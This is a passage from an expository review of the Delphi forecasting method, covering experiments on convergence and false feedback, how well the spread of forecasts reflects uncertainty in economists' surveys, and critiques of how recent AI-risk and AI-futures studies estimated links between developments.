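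When he grouped questions by their spread and averaged the errors, however, the average error rose nearly in proportion to the spread. Spread is therefore a good guide to the average error over many questions, even though it is a poor guide to the error on a single one. It worked best in combination with the students' ratings of their own knowledge. When a group rated itself highly, the median was typically about 15 per cent off if its answers hardly differed, but off by a factor of nearly five if they differed most.

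Even so, the medians missed by clearly more than random scatter would explain. If 14 people's answers scatter at random around the truth, their median should miss by roughly a quarter of a standard deviation on average. The actual misses were larger because the students tended to err in the same direction, and adding more people who share an error does not remove it. Single answers may also have hidden much of the students' uncertainty, since the distributions that Dalkey built from their low, middle and high estimates were three times as wide.

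After feedback, a given spread of answers corresponded to a larger error than before. The answers had moved together faster than they had moved towards the truth, and Dalkey concluded that "too much convergence has occurred". This is the most important result in the series for anyone who reads the final interquartile range as a measure of uncertainty, because feedback has compressed that range. The first-round range was the better guide to error. Dalkey suggested telling each panellist only where their answer ranked in the group, so that nobody had a median to aim at.

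### Who moves and who holds firm

Convergence alone can't explain why the medians improved, because if everybody moved exactly to the median, the spread would vanish and the median would stay the same. For each question, Dalkey divided the students into holdouts, who kept their first answer, and swingers, who changed it. In the first round, the holdouts were more accurate than both the swingers and the group as a whole.

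The group's mean can improve without anyone learning anything about the subject if swingers move toward it and holdouts don't. Suppose the true answer is 50, two holdouts say 45 and 55, and two swingers say 80 and 100. The mean is 70. If the swingers each move halfway to the mean, to 75 and 85, the new mean is 65. But if the true answer is 100, the same movement makes the mean less accurate. The mean moves toward the holdouts' estimates, so it improves only when the holdouts are more accurate than the swingers.

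In Dalkey's data, the further a student's answer was from the median, the more likely the student was to change it, so the holdouts were mostly people already near the middle. A median usually beats most of the individual answers, so anyone close to it will look accurate too. The data therefore don't quite establish that better-informed people hold firm, since the holdouts may just have had no reason to change their answers.

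The students showed some sign of real learning. After feedback, the whole group beat the holdouts on 125 questions, up from 94, an increase that convergence alone can't produce. Among students equally far from the median, those further from the truth also changed their answers more. Dalkey described two forces acting on each student, a strong pull towards the median and a weak pull towards the truth, which he could not explain.

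Organisers can't easily tell in advance who should stick to their estimates. In several experiments, Dalkey selected the students who rated themselves most knowledgeable, and they never did better than the full group.

### False feedback

If people move towards the median mostly to conform, they should do so even when the median is false. Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer (1975), in *Experiments in Delphi Methodology*, tried this with a class that was rating the importance of nine goals for a hypothetical transport scheme on a nine-point scale. After each round, the participants saw a chart of everyone's ratings and the mean. After the first round, the experimenters secretly replaced the chart for one goal, keeping building and running costs low, with a false chart whose mean was far from the real one. They chose that goal because the class seemed to agree on it and would be surprised by the false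 result.

In the second round, some participants moved towards the false mean, and the ratings as a whole shifted towards it. Participants could instead have ignored it or exaggerated their ratings in the other direction to pull the group back. Most of the shift disappeared in the third round.

Scheibe and colleagues thought that a small part of the effect was permanent. The mean rating ended about 0.3 points from where it had started. However, the mean ratings of two other goals, for which the feedback was accurate throughout, drifted by about 0.6 and 0.9 points over the same period, so the remaining shift may be ordinary drift. The movement in the second round is much harder to explain as drift.

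Dalkey had some evidence that people converge very little when they express personal values. This suggests that they may not be especially easy to sway on importance ratings, even though such ratings have no correct answer. Competence does not seem to give much protection against a false group answer. A later experimenter asked people with more than enough mathematics for the task to estimate the areas of irregular shapes, then showed them a false group answer, and most moved their estimates towards it.

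### Bankers' forecasts

Brockhoff's *The Performance of Forecasting Groups in Computer Dialogue and Face-to-face Discussion* tested forecasting more directly than the work on almanac questions and transport goals. In 1973 Brockhoff recruited 32 employees of local banks in Kiel, Germany, and divided them at random into Delphi groups of five, seven, nine and eleven. Each group answered factual questions about finance and also made forecasts, mostly for the following six months, so that he could check them soon afterwards. Each question went through five rounds on computer terminals. People whose answers lay outside the quartiles could send the others an anonymous argument.

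For each group, the table shows the share of questions on which answers varied less in round five than in round one, and the typical error as a percentage of the correct answer.

| Questions | Group size | Less spread by round 5 | Error, round 1 | Error, round 3 | Error, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 5 | 100% | 20% | 18% | 27% |
| Factual | 7 | 90% | 13% | 7% | 11% |
| Factual | 9 | 90% | 22% | 9% | 16% |
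| Factual | 11 | 100% | 24% | 23% | 22% |
| Forecasts | 5 | 80% | 28% | 28% | 35% |
| Forecasts | 7 | 80% | 44% | 43% | 36% |
| Forecasts | 9 | 100% | 25% | 16% | 16% |
| Forecasts | 11 | 100% | 12% | 10% | 10% |

Estimates converged in nearly every case, but they did not become consistently more accurate. The group of five drew closer together on every factual question, yet its typical error rose from 20 to 27 per cent. Across all groups, Brockhoff found no significant difference in error between rounds for either type of question. With only four groups, the test could have missed a moderate improvement, and most groups did slightly better by the third round. Brockhoff advised against running more than three rounds.

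The group of seven was the best on facts and the worst on forecasts, and the reverse was true of the group of eleven. Brockhoff's test suggests that the differences between groups are very unlikely to be chance, but it treats five rounds by the same people on the same questions as five independent results. With only one group of each size, the reversal could be luck, though it is still some evidence against picking forecasters by their general knowledge. Picking them by self-rated expertise would not have worked either, because the bankers who rated themselves highest on a question did not reliably have the smallest errors. The bankers' ratings mostly followed their years in banking and their department.

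### Sackman's attack

Sackman (1974), in the RAND report *Delphi Assessment*, judged Delphi by the professional standards for opinion questionnaires and for experiments on people. He concluded that it was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, in principle and probably in practice. He would have kept it at most as an informal way to stimulate ideas, and he told users to hire social scientists trained in psychological measurement instead.

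Sackman's critique drew angry replies. Helmer called it a vituperative attack that rested almost entirely on misconceptions, and the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* devoted a whole issue to responses in 1975. That year Linstone and Turoff, the editors of the standard handbook, described Delphi as "more of an art than a science". They saw this as a reason not to fix its definition too early, but Sackman would have taken it as an admission that the method was unscientific.

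Sackman overstated his case if he meant that nobody had tested the method, since Dalkey's experiments used control groups and found a modest benefit. But those experiments tested students on almanac questions. The reports that made Delphi famous contained experts' forecasts for decades ahead, and Sackman had a point about those. More than 20 years after his critique, Rowe and Wright (1996) still listed too little evidence of validity and poorly conducted early studies among the main criticisms of Delphi. They added that they and their colleagues had found fault with the methods of newer evaluations too.

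### Estimates that nobody can check

Most pairwise estimates can never be checked against a right answer, unlike the estimates in the experiments on accuracy. Suppose a panel gives each of ten developments a 20 per cent chance and answers all 90 questions of the form "if A happens, how likely is B?" If the 20 per cent is right, two of the ten will happen on average, so only about 18 of the 90 answers can be checked against an outcome. Even then, a single outcome is weak evidence. If A happens and B follows, the right answer could still have been 25 per cent or 60 per cent.

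Dalkey thought the evidence from almanac questions probably applied to forecasts too. In other work on short-range predictions, the answers had the same sort of distribution and converged in the same way, though he wanted better-controlled studies to confirm this. He also cited an experiment by Campbell in which graduate students, some with business experience, forecast 16 economic indices. The Delphi groups were more accurate on 13, and groups free to work as they liked were more accurate on two.

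That is the most favourable result for Delphi in this early literature, but economic indices have long published histories, from which the students could learn a good deal. There is no comparable record of AI systems taking over AI research. The benefit Dalkey found also depended on the panellists who kept their estimates being closer to the truth. On a question without data, those who hold firm may be only the most committed to their views, and the panel would then move towards them in the same way.

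The questions also differ in difficulty. Dalkey's students made their smallest errors when they had about 30 seconds per question, but he warned against extending this result to more complex estimates, such as when a technology will arrive. A conditional probability is more complex still, because the panellist has to imagine that A has happened and then judge how likely B is.

Without knowing the correct answers, an organiser can still test whether feedback changes pairwise estimates, though not which estimates are right. One way is to divide the panel at random, show the medians to one half and only the reasons to the other, and compare their revised estimates. If only the half that saw the medians converges, most of the agreement came from seeing the medians.

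### The panel of 272 experts on AI risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study far larger than the early experiments. In late 2025, 272 experts from many countries assessed 24 AI risks over three rounds, from false information to the concentration of power. They judged how likely and how severe the harm would be within five years, which sectors and groups were most vulnerable, and who was responsible for dealing with it. In each round they gave ratings and reasons, saw those of their peers and could revise earlier answers. Many became co-authors of the report, but their individual answers stayed anonymous.

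The panel estimated the 24 risks under two scenarios, but nobody asked it how far one risk would raise or lower another. In the first scenario, governments and companies carry on as they are. In the second, they adopt pragmatic measures against the risks. The panel gave 18 of the risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic harm in the first scenario. In the second, it gave only five a chance of more than 10 per cent: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power. In a cross-impact matrix, these estimates would fill a single row, showing the effect of one package of measures on 24 outcomes. A matrix of the risks themselves would have needed 552 estimates from each expert in each round.

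The list of risks would also have been hard to turn into a matrix. "Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems that can help design weapons, and "weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who use AI to do so. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs in both. If one event can count as both A and B, then P(B|A) is high by definition and isn't evidence that A causes B. The description of another risk, competitive dynamics, already includes the causal claim that a race between developers makes them more likely to release unsafe systems.

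Experts could also interpret the word "catastrophic" differently. It could mean more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy. A loss of 100 billion dollars seems by far the most likely of these, so two experts with identical views about AI could give quite different probabilities if one was thinking of money and the other of deaths. Saeri and colleagues recognise this, and also that small changes to the definitions could push some risks across the 10 per cent threshold.

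For dangerous capabilities, the panel's average probability of catastrophe without new measures was 21.5 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 16.9 to 26.4. The interval shows how precisely the study measured the average, not how widely expert opinion varied, and it shrinks as the panel grows, however much the panellists disagree. If 100 experts had rated this risk, an interval of that width would imply a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points in their answers. The team has published its data, so readers can compute the interquartile range.

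Saeri and colleagues give two reasons for choosing Delphi: panellists can clear up disagreements that come only from misread definitions, and the method reduces biases such as conformity. The first reason is plausible, and the second is partly right. Anonymity removes the pressure to agree with a famous colleague, but in the experiments with false feedback, people also conformed to an anonymous average.

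### A panel that looked for disagreement

Organisers of a policy Delphi, a variant that Turoff proposed in 1970, try to map disagreement instead of reducing it. An early example, Irene Anne Jillson's 1970s study of US drug policy, shows how an average can hide disagreement. Her panel rated the feasibility of 55 objectives on a five-point scale. The average rating was "may or may not be feasible" for 21 objectives, but that was the most common answer for only eight of them. On another eleven, the panel's answers were split between camps or scattered across the scale.

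*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2024 policy Delphi on the future of AI governance in Europe. Policymakers, academics, think tanks and a few people from industry rated how likely and how desirable various policies were. They rated some policies, such as giving citizens a greater part in decisions, as desirable but not very likely. The panel was evidently able to judge desirability and probability separately, which is one reassuring sign, because the two ratings were closely related in Gordon and Helmer's 1964 study.

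The study by Ojanen and colleagues can't show what feedback does to estimates. They gave the panel only general findings from the first round and then asked new questions about more specific policies, so there is no change in answers between rounds to measure. They wanted to widen the range of options and saw no need for the experts to refine their earlier answers, which is reasonable for a policy Delphi.

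Participation was low from the start and then fell. The team invited 203 experts, and 22 replied in the first round and 19 in the second. Seven of those 19 were new, because the team had opened the second round to people who had missed the first, so only 12 experts answered both times. The study reports a return rate of 63 per cent, which is the share of second-round respondents who had also answered the first. Only 55 per cent of the original 22 came back. Jillson had expected to hear from about half of her panel in the second round and was delighted to get 71 per cent.

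Ojanen and colleagues saw no systematic difference between the answers of new and returning experts, but with seven people in one group and twelve in the other, they could have detected only a large one.

In a Delphi study that does measure convergence, drop-out can make the panel appear to converge even though nobody has changed their mind. The eight first-round answers in the earlier worked example were 5, 10, 15, 20, 30, 40, 60 and 80 per cent. If the two panellists with the highest answers leave and the other six repeat theirs, the interquartile range falls from 37.5 percentage points to 20, and the median falls from 25 per cent to 17.5. People whose answers are far from the group's may well be the most likely to leave, so organisers should compare rounds using only the panellists who answered both.

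## Spread and uncertainty among professional economic forecasters

A panel's answers can converge without any panellist becoming more certain. To find out how closely the spread of answers follows panellists' own uncertainty, researchers need people who state both a best estimate and how uncertain they are, but most Delphi panellists give only a single number. Professional economic forecasters have given both for decades. Economists forecast inflation and growth every quarter in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, which began in 1968, and the European Central Bank's survey of the same name, which began in 1999. Each economist gives a best estimate, or point forecast, and assigns probabilities to ranges of possible outcomes. One might put 20 per cent on inflation between 1.5 and 2 per cent, 50 per cent on 2 to 2.5, and the rest on higher figures.

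The official figures come out later, so researchers can also measure the forecasters' errors. Neither survey is a Delphi panel, since the economists don't revise their answers after seeing a summary of everyone else's. This makes the surveys useful here, because feedback hasn't narrowed the spread of answers.

### The two parts of a panel's uncertainty

Researchers pool the forecasters' distributions by averaging them. This is like picking a forecaster at random and then drawing an outcome from that person's distribution. The variance of the pooled distribution (the average squared distance from its mean) has two parts:

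Var(pooled) = (1/n) Σ σᵢ² + (1/n) Σ (μᵢ − μ̄)²

If forecaster i's distribution has mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ², and μ̄ is the average of the forecasters' means, then the variance of their equally weighted combined distribution is the average of σᵢ² plus the average of (μᵢ − μ̄)². The first term is the forecasters' average own uncertainty, and the second is their disagreement. The two terms add because an outcome drawn from forecaster i's distribution has an expected squared distance from μ̄ of σᵢ² + (μᵢ − μ̄)². *Uncertain and Asymmetric Forecasts* (Vansteenberghe, 2024) traces the formula to *Consensus and Uncertainty in Economic Prediction* (Zarnowitz and Lambros, 1987).

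Spread reflects only the second part. To see how much that can leave out, imagine two panels of four experts who estimate how many months development A would bring development B forward.

| | Best estimates (months) | Each expert's standard deviation | Average own variance | Variance of the estimates | Pooled variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 12 | 144 | 0 | 144 |
| Panel 2 | 0, 8, 16, 24 | 8 | 64 | 80 | 144 |

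The two panels are equally uncertain overall, but the interquartile range of the estimates is 0 months in the first and 16 in the second. If the distributions in the first panel are bell-shaped, each of its experts sees about a one-in-six chance that A would *delay* B. A reader who sees only "median 12 months, interquartile range 0" would think there was little uncertainty.

The same thing happens with events that either occur or don't. If B counts as 1 when it happens and 0 when it doesn't, a panellist who gives it probability p has an own variance of p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when p is 50 per cent. If all the panellists answer 50 per cent, the spread is zero but each is as unsure of the outcome as possible. If half the panel answers 10 per cent and the other half 90, the pooled variance is again 0.25, but 0.16 of it comes from disagreement.

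Convergence in the first worked example reduced the interquartile range by more than half. By the formula, however, the pooled variance fell by only about 4 per cent, from 0.219 to 0.210, because most of the initial variance did not come from disagreement.

Two panellists can also answer 50 per cent for different reasons. One may have studied the question for years and think both outcomes are equally likely, while the other may have no idea. The second would presumably change the answer much more readily on seeing new evidence. Kutej and Rass (2026), in *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, similarly criticise risk assessments that give a single probability with no range and no visible assumptions.

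### American forecasts, 1968 to 1981

Zarnowitz and Lambros studied 80 people who had each answered at least 12 of the 51 US surveys between late 1968 and mid-1981. Their data included about 1,700 distributions each for inflation and for growth in the money value of national output. The table compares the standard deviation of the point forecasts (spread) with the average standard deviation of the individual distributions (own uncertainty). All figures are in percentage points, and a negative error means the forecasts were too low.

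| Quarters to the end of the forecast year | Growth: spread | Growth: own uncertainty | Inflation: spread | Inflation: own uncertainty | Inflation: average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1½ | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.34 | 0.76 | −0.19 |
| 2½ | 0.63 | 0.91 | 0.46 | 0.83 | −0.50 |
| 3½ | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.90 | −0.72 |
| 4½ | 1.14 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.86 | −1.20 |

The spread between forecasters' predictions was smaller than the forecasters' own uncertainty in seven of the eight comparisons, and less than half as large for the shortest-range forecasts. It also varied much more from year to year. Zarnowitz and Lambros doubted that real uncertainty about a large economy would vary so erratically, and concluded that spread probably often understates uncertainty and may exaggerate changes in it.

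The forecasters' own uncertainty was not a perfect guide either. The averages and standard deviations of the inflation errors imply that the group's mean forecast typically missed by about 0.5 points at the shortest horizon and about 1.9 at the longest. The forecasters' distributions were therefore somewhat too wide late in the year and far too narrow a year ahead.

With all horizons combined, the correlation between spread and forecasters' own uncertainty was 0.71 for growth and 0.53 for inflation, partly because both tend to be larger for longer forecasts. At single horizons, the correlations ranged from −0.24 to 0.76 for growth and from −0.28 to 0.53 for inflation, each based on only 10 to 13 yearly observations. An extra point of spread went with only about 0.2 points of extra own uncertainty.

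Spread performed best as a measure of uncertainty when it came from a different group of forecasters. Joseph Livingston, a newspaper columnist, had long collected economists' point forecasts of inflation, and many researchers used the spread of those forecasts to measure uncertainty. Over 13 years, that spread had a correlation of more than 0.8 with how uncertain forecasters in the other survey were about their own forecasts. Zarnowitz and Lambros welcomed this as direct support for the practice, but urged caution because the samples were small and the surveys did not match exactly.

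They also suggested why the link between spread and uncertainty might be weak. When the future is unusually uncertain, a forecaster who departs from the consensus risks an embarrassing error, so forecasters have more reason to find out what others expect and stay close to it. Spread could therefore shrink as uncertainty grows.

### European forecasts since 1999

Abel, Rich and colleagues (2016) ran a similar comparison in *The Measurement and Behavior of Uncertainty*, using euro-area forecasts of inflation, growth and unemployment from 1999 to 2013. They concluded that spread is not a reliable proxy for uncertainty.

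An earlier version of the study, by Rich, Song and Tracy (2012), reports correlations between spread and uncertainty in forecasts of inflation and growth from 1999 to 2011. One of its measures of spread is the interquartile range of the point forecasts, as in most Delphi studies. The matching measure of uncertainty is the median, across forecasters, of the interquartile range of each forecaster's distribution. For inflation a year ahead, the correlation between these measures was 0.17 over the whole period and −0.51 up to mid-2007, before the financial crisis. In those calmer years, individual forecasters tended to be more certain in quarters when they disagreed more with each other.

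Rich and colleagues ran eight such tests, one for each combination of two variables, two horizons and two ways of measuring. Over the whole period, the spread of forecasts never accounted for more than about 20 per cent of the variation in forecasters' own uncertainty. Up to mid-2007, six of the eight correlations were negative.

Growth forecasts from early 2009 were excluded because the questionnaire's lowest range was "−1 per cent or less", and many forecasters expected growth well below −1 per cent. Together, forecasters put more than 60 per cent of their probability in that range, so their distributions looked narrow and measured uncertainty fell during the worst of the recession. The central bank added ten lower ranges for the next survey. Impact scores capped at +3 can hide disagreement in the same way, because experts who expect effects of different sizes beyond the cap must all answer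 +3.

Rich and colleagues also tested whether forecasters made larger errors when they had been less sure, and found essentially no relationship. The errors were much more volatile than the uncertainty measures, with a standard deviation almost seven times as large for inflation and more than ten times as large for growth. The forecasters may still have had some sense of when they might be wrong, because a forecaster can be right to be very unsure and still come close to the outcome by luck, and the inflation test had only 49 quarters of overlapping forecasts. The test also didn't examine the relationship between spread and error, which Dalkey had found to be weak among his students.

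Rich and Tracy (2018), in *A Closer Look at the Behavior of Uncertainty and Disagreement*, compared how unsure individual forecasters were with how far their forecasts were from everyone else's between 1999 and 2017. They called the relationship economically insignificant, both before and after the financial crisis. Uncertainty depended heavily on the person, since some forecasters were consistently surer than others, while disagreement depended more on the date, which is a good reason not to expect one to track the other.

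### When spread is informative

Other researchers have found stronger links between spread and uncertainty, though they disagree about when those links hold. Rich and Tracy describe a 2010 study in which Lahiri and Sheng argued that spread is a better guide to uncertainty in calm periods. Boero, Smith and Wallis found nearly the opposite in a Bank of England survey. The link was weak in their first study but strong once they added data from the financial crisis, mainly because of the crisis's opening phase. They concluded that large changes in spread are useful but small ones mean little.

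More recent euro-area data seem to support Boero and his colleagues. Vansteenberghe, whose figures run to 2026, finds that forecasters' own uncertainty and their disagreement rise steeply as the average inflation forecast climbs above the European Central Bank's 2 per cent target. When the average forecast rises from 2 to 3 per cent, the average own variance rises from about 0.38 to 1.24, and the variance between forecasters increases by about 1. Below the target, own uncertainty hardly changes. The 2021–2023 surge in inflation, which came after Rich and Tracy's data end, therefore pushed both measures up together. Their exact levels in those years are doubtful, because many forecasters put a lot of probability into the open-ended top range.

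Over the whole period in Vansteenberghe's data, individual forecasters' own uncertainty makes up 73 per cent of the total variance. The other 27 per cent is disagreement between forecasters, which is the only part that spread measures.

The pattern may not hold for people outside the profession. According to *Agreed and Disagreed Uncertainty* (2023), disagreement among US consumers and economic uncertainty are strongly *negatively* correlated. Consumers in the survey it uses mostly choose between answers such as "better" and "worse". Perhaps a crisis makes the future very uncertain but also leads nearly everyone to answer "worse".

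A sharp rise in the spread of forecasts is some evidence that uncertainty has risen, but a small spread is poor evidence that uncertainty is low. Researchers can't detect such a rise with most pairwise studies, because each question appears in only one study and there is no earlier spread to compare with.

### Errors that everyone shares

Spread also doesn't measure errors that the whole panel shares. Suppose 40 forecasters all overlook the same cause of inflation, which lowers each forecast by 2 percentage points, and their forecasts vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Their average forecast will be about 2 points too low, although the spread is 0.5.

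American forecasters in the 1970s underestimated inflation by an average of 1.2 percentage points over the longest horizon, while the standard deviation of their forecasts was 0.7 points. Euro-area forecasters disagreed more than usual during the 2021–23 inflation surge, but their average forecast peaked at 5.1 per cent, while actual inflation peaked at 10.6 per cent.

Zarnowitz and Lambros point out that forecasters use much of the same public information and many of the same techniques, and may copy one another. Still, the average of many forecasts had generally been more accurate over time than most of the individual forecasters, so their errors were not all shared. Averaging helps, but how much depends on how independent the panellists are.

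AI experts may also rely on the same few papers and benchmark results. In a pairwise study, one shared mistake can affect many answers. If the whole panel overestimates what automated research can do without more computing power, all its estimates of how automated research affects other developments may be too high and still have small interquartile ranges.

### Two camps in one range

Zarnowitz and Lambros warn that an average may represent no meaningful consensus when forecasters rely on very different models and their forecasts form separate clusters. An interquartile range doesn't reveal this. Here are two invented panels answering the question "If A happens, how likely is B?":

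| | Answers (per cent) | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel 1 | 15, 25, 35, 45, 55, 65, 75, 85 | 30 | 50 | 70 |
| Panel 2 | 30, 30, 30, 30, 70, 70, 70, 70 | 30 | 50 | 70 |

The first panel has a broad range of views. The second has two camps, which may disagree about one specific question, such as whether AI systems can do useful research without running more experiments. Evidence on that question could settle most of the dispute, so the organisers should report both camps and their reasons.

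The interquartile range may not reflect a minority view at all. If eight of ten panellists answer 20 per cent and two answer 80, both quartiles are 20 and the interquartile range is zero.

### What to ask for instead

Organisers can show every answer as a dot on a line. This takes no extra time for the panellists and shows groups of similar answers as well as outliers. It doesn't show how unsure each panellist is, so organisers also need to ask each one for a range.

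Each panellist could estimate a shift in timing by giving a middle estimate, a low figure with a 10 per cent chance that the true shift is smaller, and a high figure with a 10 per cent chance that it is larger. One might answer 12 months, with a range from −3 to 30. These ranges show how serious a disagreement is. Estimates of 10 and 20 months are easy to reconcile if both panellists give ranges from 0 to 40, but not if one gives 8 to 12 and the other 18 to 22.

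A range around a conditional probability needs more explanation, because the probability already expresses doubt about whether B will happen. The organisers could ask panellists for the range in which their answer would probably fall after a month of studying the question. Without such a definition, panellists will mean different things by their ranges, so the ranges won't be comparable.

For the few most important pairs, organisers can ask for a full distribution, as the economic surveys do. Euro-area forecasters use nearly six ranges on average, so they evidently don't find the format too fiddly. The ranges should extend well beyond what the organisers expect, to avoid a repeat of 2009. Organisers should also keep the individual distributions after pooling them. Vansteenberghe shows that two forecasters can both see more risk on the high side while their pooled distribution leans towards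 the low side, because their centres differ.

Giving three figures for each of the 90 ordered pairs among ten developments takes time, because each panellist has to supply 270 figures per round. Most studies could therefore ask for ranges on only some of the pairs.

Individual ranges can be too narrow as well. Rich and colleagues cite research by Kenny, Kostka and Masera, who found that euro-area forecasters were overconfident, with too many outcomes falling outside every range they had given any probability. Researchers could discover this because inflation and growth figures arrive every few months, but they can't check estimates for most pairs of AI developments this way.

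Even the 84 quarterly surveys before 2020 gave researchers almost no evidence of how forecasters behave when they expect high inflation, because the average euro-area inflation forecast was above 2 per cent in only nine of them. An AI panel judging the effects of automated research has even less evidence. The variance formula still applies to its answers, but nobody knows whether disagreement would make up 27 per cent of the total, as it does among the economists, or a much larger or smaller share.

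## How studies of AI futures have filled in the pairs

Researchers can measure a panel's disagreement about how one AI development affects another only if they ask the panel about that effect. Several studies of AI futures present such effects as results, and their figures come from very different sources.

*A Hybrid Method of Analyzing Patents for Sustainable Technology Management* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2016) links 13 technologies used in humanoid robots. *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) combines 47 possible conditions of advanced AI, such as an arms race between countries, in a morphological model (a grid of factors and the states each could take). *Brace for Impact* (Gerlich, 2024) uses a Delphi panel to trace the consequences of AI and geopolitics up to 2040. The appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age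 of AI*, a guide for European decision-makers with evidence up to February 2026, describes how four drivers of AI progress affect one another.

| | What the study linked | Source of the links | Scale | Rounds | Disagreement about links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 13 robot technologies | Patents | 0 to 1 | None | None, since nobody gave estimates |
| Kilian and colleagues | 47 conditions | Calculations from ratings of single conditions | Averages and correlations | One | Not collected |
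| Gerlich | AI, geopolitics and their consequences | Scenarios that 30 specialists reviewed | One probability per link | Three | Not reported |
| appliedAI Institute | Four drivers | The institute's own descriptions | Words only | None reported | Not reported |

### Where the links came from

Kim and colleagues considered expert judgement slow, costly and subjective, so they used patents instead. They collected US patents on humanoid robots from 2015 or earlier and sorted 776 of them into 13 technologies, using software that finds groups of related words. A patent could belong to several technologies. To measure the effect of technology A on technology B, they calculated the share of patents on A that also covered B, and averaged it with a second measure based on B's keywords.

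One of the strongest links, at 0.62, ran from robots for hospital ward rounds to remote stations. Kim and colleagues expected growing demand for the robots to increase demand for the stations. They may be right, but the patents show only that inventors often describe the two together. One company, InTouch Technologies, led the patenting in both, so the link may partly reflect the design of its products.

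For the first measure, the team used only the 447 patents that covered at least two technologies, which also raised the figures. Suppose that 100 patents cover A, that 50 of these cover nothing else, and that 31 also cover B. B then appears in 31 per cent of the patents on A, but in 62 per cent once the single-technology patents are excluded. Kim and colleagues knew that excluding patents lost information and added the keyword measure to compensate. Even a correct share would mean little without the share of *all* the patents that covered B as a baseline.

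Kilian and colleagues asked people about one condition at a time. In a single survey, 79 people rated how likely the conditions were and 42 rated how much each would affect society and security. Some participants worried that several conditions depended on others. The researchers told them to judge each one independently, because they planned to evaluate the connections separately. The survey therefore didn't record the views that at least some respondents had about the connections.

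Gerlich recruited 30 senior specialists from organisations such as Microsoft, OpenAI and the United Nations. Their answers to open questions in the first round produced more than 1,900 factors. The research team condensed these into scenarios, which the specialists evaluated in the second round and reviewed again in the third. A computer simulation followed. Gerlich does not reproduce the questionnaire or describe any question about how far one development would change the chance of another. He also does not make clear which of his probabilities came from the panel and which from the simulation.

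The appliedAI Institute describes in words how AI developments affect one another, without scoring the effects. For example, it expects better planning and tool use in AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks) to make robots more capable. Where it lists these effects, it does not say who judged them.

### What single estimates leave out

Kilian and colleagues combined two conditions by averaging their likelihood scores. Artificial general intelligence scored 0.51 and a competitive takeoff, in which states and companies race to make rapid progress, scored 0.55, so the pair got 0.53. The probability that both happen cannot be 0.53, because it cannot be higher than the 0.51 for general intelligence alone. The two scores allow any joint probability from 6 to 51 per cent. The chance of a competitive takeoff if general intelligence arrives could therefore be anything from 12 to 100 per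 cent, and no other question in the survey narrows that range.

The scores may not be probabilities. Respondents gave advanced AI a 42 per cent likelihood of arriving within 20 years, 66 per cent of arriving in 20 to 40 years and 43 per cent of arriving later, which adds up to 151 per cent. The periods overlap by a few years, but surely not by enough to explain the excess. The total may be this high because the researchers had described the exercise as ranking rather than prediction. If so, the average shows roughly how highly people rated the two conditions, but not whether they would occur together.

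Kilian and colleagues also calculated correlations between conditions and concluded that a change in one could influence another. But ratings can be correlated even if no respondent believes that one condition affects another. For example, someone impressed by recent progress might rate both a sudden jump in capability and an arms race as likely without thinking that either would cause the other.

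Gerlich's figures look more like pairwise estimates, but they are ambiguous. He reports a 90 per cent probability that AI drives unemployment up to 40–50 per cent, and a 65 per cent probability that the resulting pressures lead to social unrest. If 65 per cent is the chance of unrest *given* mass unemployment, the chance of both is 58.5 per cent. If it is already the chance of both, the chance of unrest given mass unemployment is 72 per cent. Either way, he gives no probability of unrest without mass unemployment, so readers cannot calculate how much mass unemployment changes the chance of unrest.

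The calculation is possible for one consequence, government neglect of sustainability. Gerlich gives a 75 per cent probability that mass unemployment leads to this neglect, and the same probability that the speed of AI-driven change does. He treats that speed as certain, and assuming something certain changes nothing, so 75 per cent must also be the overall probability of neglect. If these are conditional probabilities, mass unemployment has no effect on sustainability policy, which is plainly not what he means.

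The appliedAI Institute estimates the probabilities of overall outcomes for the three years its guide covers: 45 per cent that AI progress accelerates, 50 per cent that it continues at its present pace and 5 per cent that it levels off. It calls the automation of AI research the key "swing factor" between acceleration and continued pace, but does not estimate how much it would change these probabilities. If there were an even chance that AI systems would start to speed up their own development, the 45 per cent could be the average of an 80 per cent chance of acceleration if they did and 10 per cent if they didn't, or of 50 per cent if they did and 40 per cent if they didn't. These two cases would justify quite different amounts of attention to automated research.

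### Direction, sign and empty cells

The apparent direction of the patent links depends heavily on how common each technology is. If 50 patents cover A, 200 cover B and 30 cover both, the effect of A on B is 0.6 (30/50) and the effect of B on A is 0.15 (30/200). A rare technology therefore tends to look as though it affects a common one more than the reverse. Because a share of patents can't be negative, Kim and colleagues also couldn't record one technology holding back another.

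Gerlich starts from the idea that AI and geopolitics affect each other in feedback loops. Some of his chains run from AI to conflict between countries, but none runs the other way, for instance from rivalry between the United States and China to the pace of AI development. Many of the probabilities are also identical. Greater public anxiety has a 70 per cent probability after each of six causes, including the spread of nationalism, a wider war in Ukraine and dependence on China's economy. The specialists may have thought these causes equally worrying, or perhaps nobody judged the links one by one.

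The appliedAI Institute comes closest to a matrix of AI developments. Its four drivers form 12 ordered pairs. It lists seven interactions, and its comments on the list mention two more, marked here with an asterisk. One of the seven concerns causal AI, an approach to learning cause and effect, which the table includes under architectures.

| Effect of the row on the column | Architectures and training | Agentic autonomy | Automation of AI research | Robotics |
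|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architectures and training | – | Better reasoning makes agents more reliable | More capable models contribute more to research | Causal understanding helps robots act in the world |
| Agentic autonomy | | – | Better agents do more of the research* | Better planning improves robot control |
| Automation of AI research | AI-assisted research finds new architectures sooner | Faster software development speeds up work on agents | – | |
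| Robotics | Data from working robots improves models* | | Physical automation speeds up hardware research | – |

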